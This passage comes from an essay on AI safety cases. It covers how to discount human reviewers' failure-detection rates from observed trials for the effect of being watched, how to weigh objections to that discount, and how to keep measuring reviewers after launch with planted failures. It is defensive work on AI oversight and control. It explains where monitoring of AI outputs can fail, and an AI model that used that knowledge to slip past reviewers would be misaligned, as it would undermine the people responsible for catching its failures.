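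*Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, a later application of the method, had assessors with quantitative expertise judge the internal biases and people who knew the treatment judge the external ones. For an oversight trial, experienced reviewers could help judge the external biases, since they know how the job changes when somebody is watching. They can do this from the trial's plan, without seeing its result.

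Turner and colleagues tested their method on eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies harmful to later babies. Adjusting for bias changed the pooled odds ratio for developing the antibodies from 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46) to 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The injection still appeared to work, and the estimate barely changed, but its variance almost tripled, as if the studies had recorded well under half as many cases.

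The same could happen with the oversight trial. Suppose the assessors' 67% range for *R* runs from 1 to 2.5 and is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Combining it with the sampling error gives a central estimate of 15% for the miss rate, with an upper 95% bound of about 29%. The probability that the miss rate is at or below the acceptable 20% is only about 75%.

A safety case that requires the oversight claim to be true cannot deserve more than that 75% confidence, however strong its other parts are. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a small part of a cyber-misuse safety case. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. They expect this to be very hard to achieve.

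One remedy is to weaken the claim to "reviewers miss at most 30% of failures". With the same range for *R*, the probability that this is true is about 96%. The rest of the safety case would then have to account for up to 300 missed failures per 1,000 instead of 200, which might require giving the AI fewer permissions.

Another remedy is to find separate evidence for the original claim. In the paper with the robotics example, Barrett and colleagues note that combining alternative arguments can increase confidence by reducing the assumptions a case depends on. Rechecking decisions that reviewers made before anyone approached them would reduce those assumptions, but a second observed trial would not, because the same bias could affect both trials. Turner and colleagues expect biases to be positively correlated across studies, so averaging five observed trials would not remove an observation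 effect common to all of them.

### Objections to discounting

One objection is that the procedure makes guesses look precise, which is a serious risk when assessors choose *R* by judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise caution with absolute probabilities in safety cases, and would use them mainly for less critical systems. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest making the judgements more reproducible by using AI models as the panel of experts. But models trained on much the same literature could consistently agree on a poor estimate.

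Leaving the trial result unadjusted is also a guess, because it sets *R* at exactly 1, which is more precise than anything the assessors would propose. Turner and colleagues make a similar reply to critics of judgement, arguing that analysts already make stronger judgements when they exclude some studies on fairly arbitrary grounds and treat the rest as perfect. A developer can limit the false precision by publishing the break-even ratio first, giving *R* as a range, and showing how the answer changes between assessors.

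A better objection is that the discount may duplicate a margin already in the case. Suppose the company could accept a miss rate of 25%, but an engineer lowered this to 20% because reviewers tend to perform better in trials than in normal use. Discounting the trial result as well would correct for the same effect twice. The correct break-even ratio would be 3, not 2.25, and using the lower figure might lead the company to reject a system that was good enough.

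To prevent this, the safety case should state what each margin is for. Starting from 86% instead of 90% allows for the limited number of planted failures, so it does not duplicate a discount for observation. Observation and frequent failures can both make reviewers more alert, so separate discounts for them may well overlap. Turner and colleagues had this problem in their own example and concluded that they should have treated the dose and timing of the injections as a single bias. A local comparison avoids some of this problem by measuring the combined effect of all the differences between the two groups.

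Safety cases should not ignore observed trials, even if observation can change the result this much. An observed trial can rule a system out. If the known differences between the trial and deployment all raised detection and reviewers still missed 30% of failures in the trial, a claim that they will miss at most 20% in deployment is very hard to defend. A trial can also give useful support if its break-even ratio is far above any effect that local evidence suggests. Without the trial, the company would be relying on opinion or on an unsupported assumption about how reviewers behave.

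The objection is right about trials where the break-even ratio is close to 1 and nobody has measured the observation effect. Their results should carry almost no weight in favour of the claim. In Assurance 2.0, "reviewers did better because they were being studied" is a *defeater*, a specific reason to doubt a claim. The claim counts as unsupported until the developer has refuted the defeater or has assessed and accepted the remaining risk.

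### Measurement as a condition of the claim

Discounting can only predict how reviewers will work after launch, so the claim should last only while measurements support it. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) argues more generally that confidence in a safety argument for machine learning should change as the system operates. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also recommend monitoring to handle doubts about the environment after launch, but they warn that the monitoring can itself be doubtful, particularly when it must detect something nobody foresaw.

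For oversight, the company should say in advance what it will measure and which result would suspend the claim. Suppose it plants 50 failures a month in reviewers' normal work and suspends the claim if they miss ten or more. If the true miss rate is 10%, this rule will cause a false alarm in about one month in 40. If the rate has risen to 30%, the rule will trigger in about 96% of months. At 20%, it will trigger in only slightly more than half of months, so the company should also look at totals over several months.

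These tests have to continue for as long as the claim does, alongside rechecks of approved outputs to look for the AI's own failures.

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. The cyber-misuse case allows seven days in total: one to detect a new kind of attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the system offline. An oversight claim needs deadlines too, because with 1,000 dangerous errors a year, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 30% lets through about 17 more each month.

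### Watching reviewers permanently

A company could reduce the discount by monitoring reviewers as closely after launch as it did in the trial. If researchers recorded reviewers' screens and planted failures in 2% of outputs, the company would keep doing both. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. The safety case would then have to list the monitoring as a safeguard, because a manager who cancelled it to save money would also remove the evidence for the detection rate.

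This works only if the monitoring feels the same to reviewers. An outside researcher who promises confidentiality may affect them quite differently from a manager who has the same recordings.

The plan fails if reviewers get used to the monitoring after the trial has ended. The clinicians in Tanzania returned to their usual standard within a morning, with the observer still in the room. If reviewers miss 10% of failures in a two-week trial and the effect of being watched is an *R* of 2.25, they will miss 20% once that effect has faded completely, even with the cameras still running.

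The company can guard against this by extending the trial until the detection rate stops falling. It doesn't need to know whether people are still reacting to being watched at that point, because the monitoring will continue. Slow complacency could still lower the rate months later, which is another reason to keep measuring.

Monitoring probably keeps its effect longer when reviewers regularly see that somebody uses the results, but that may also stress them more. A company unwilling to watch its reviewers this closely for as long as the system runs should base its safety case on the discounted rate.
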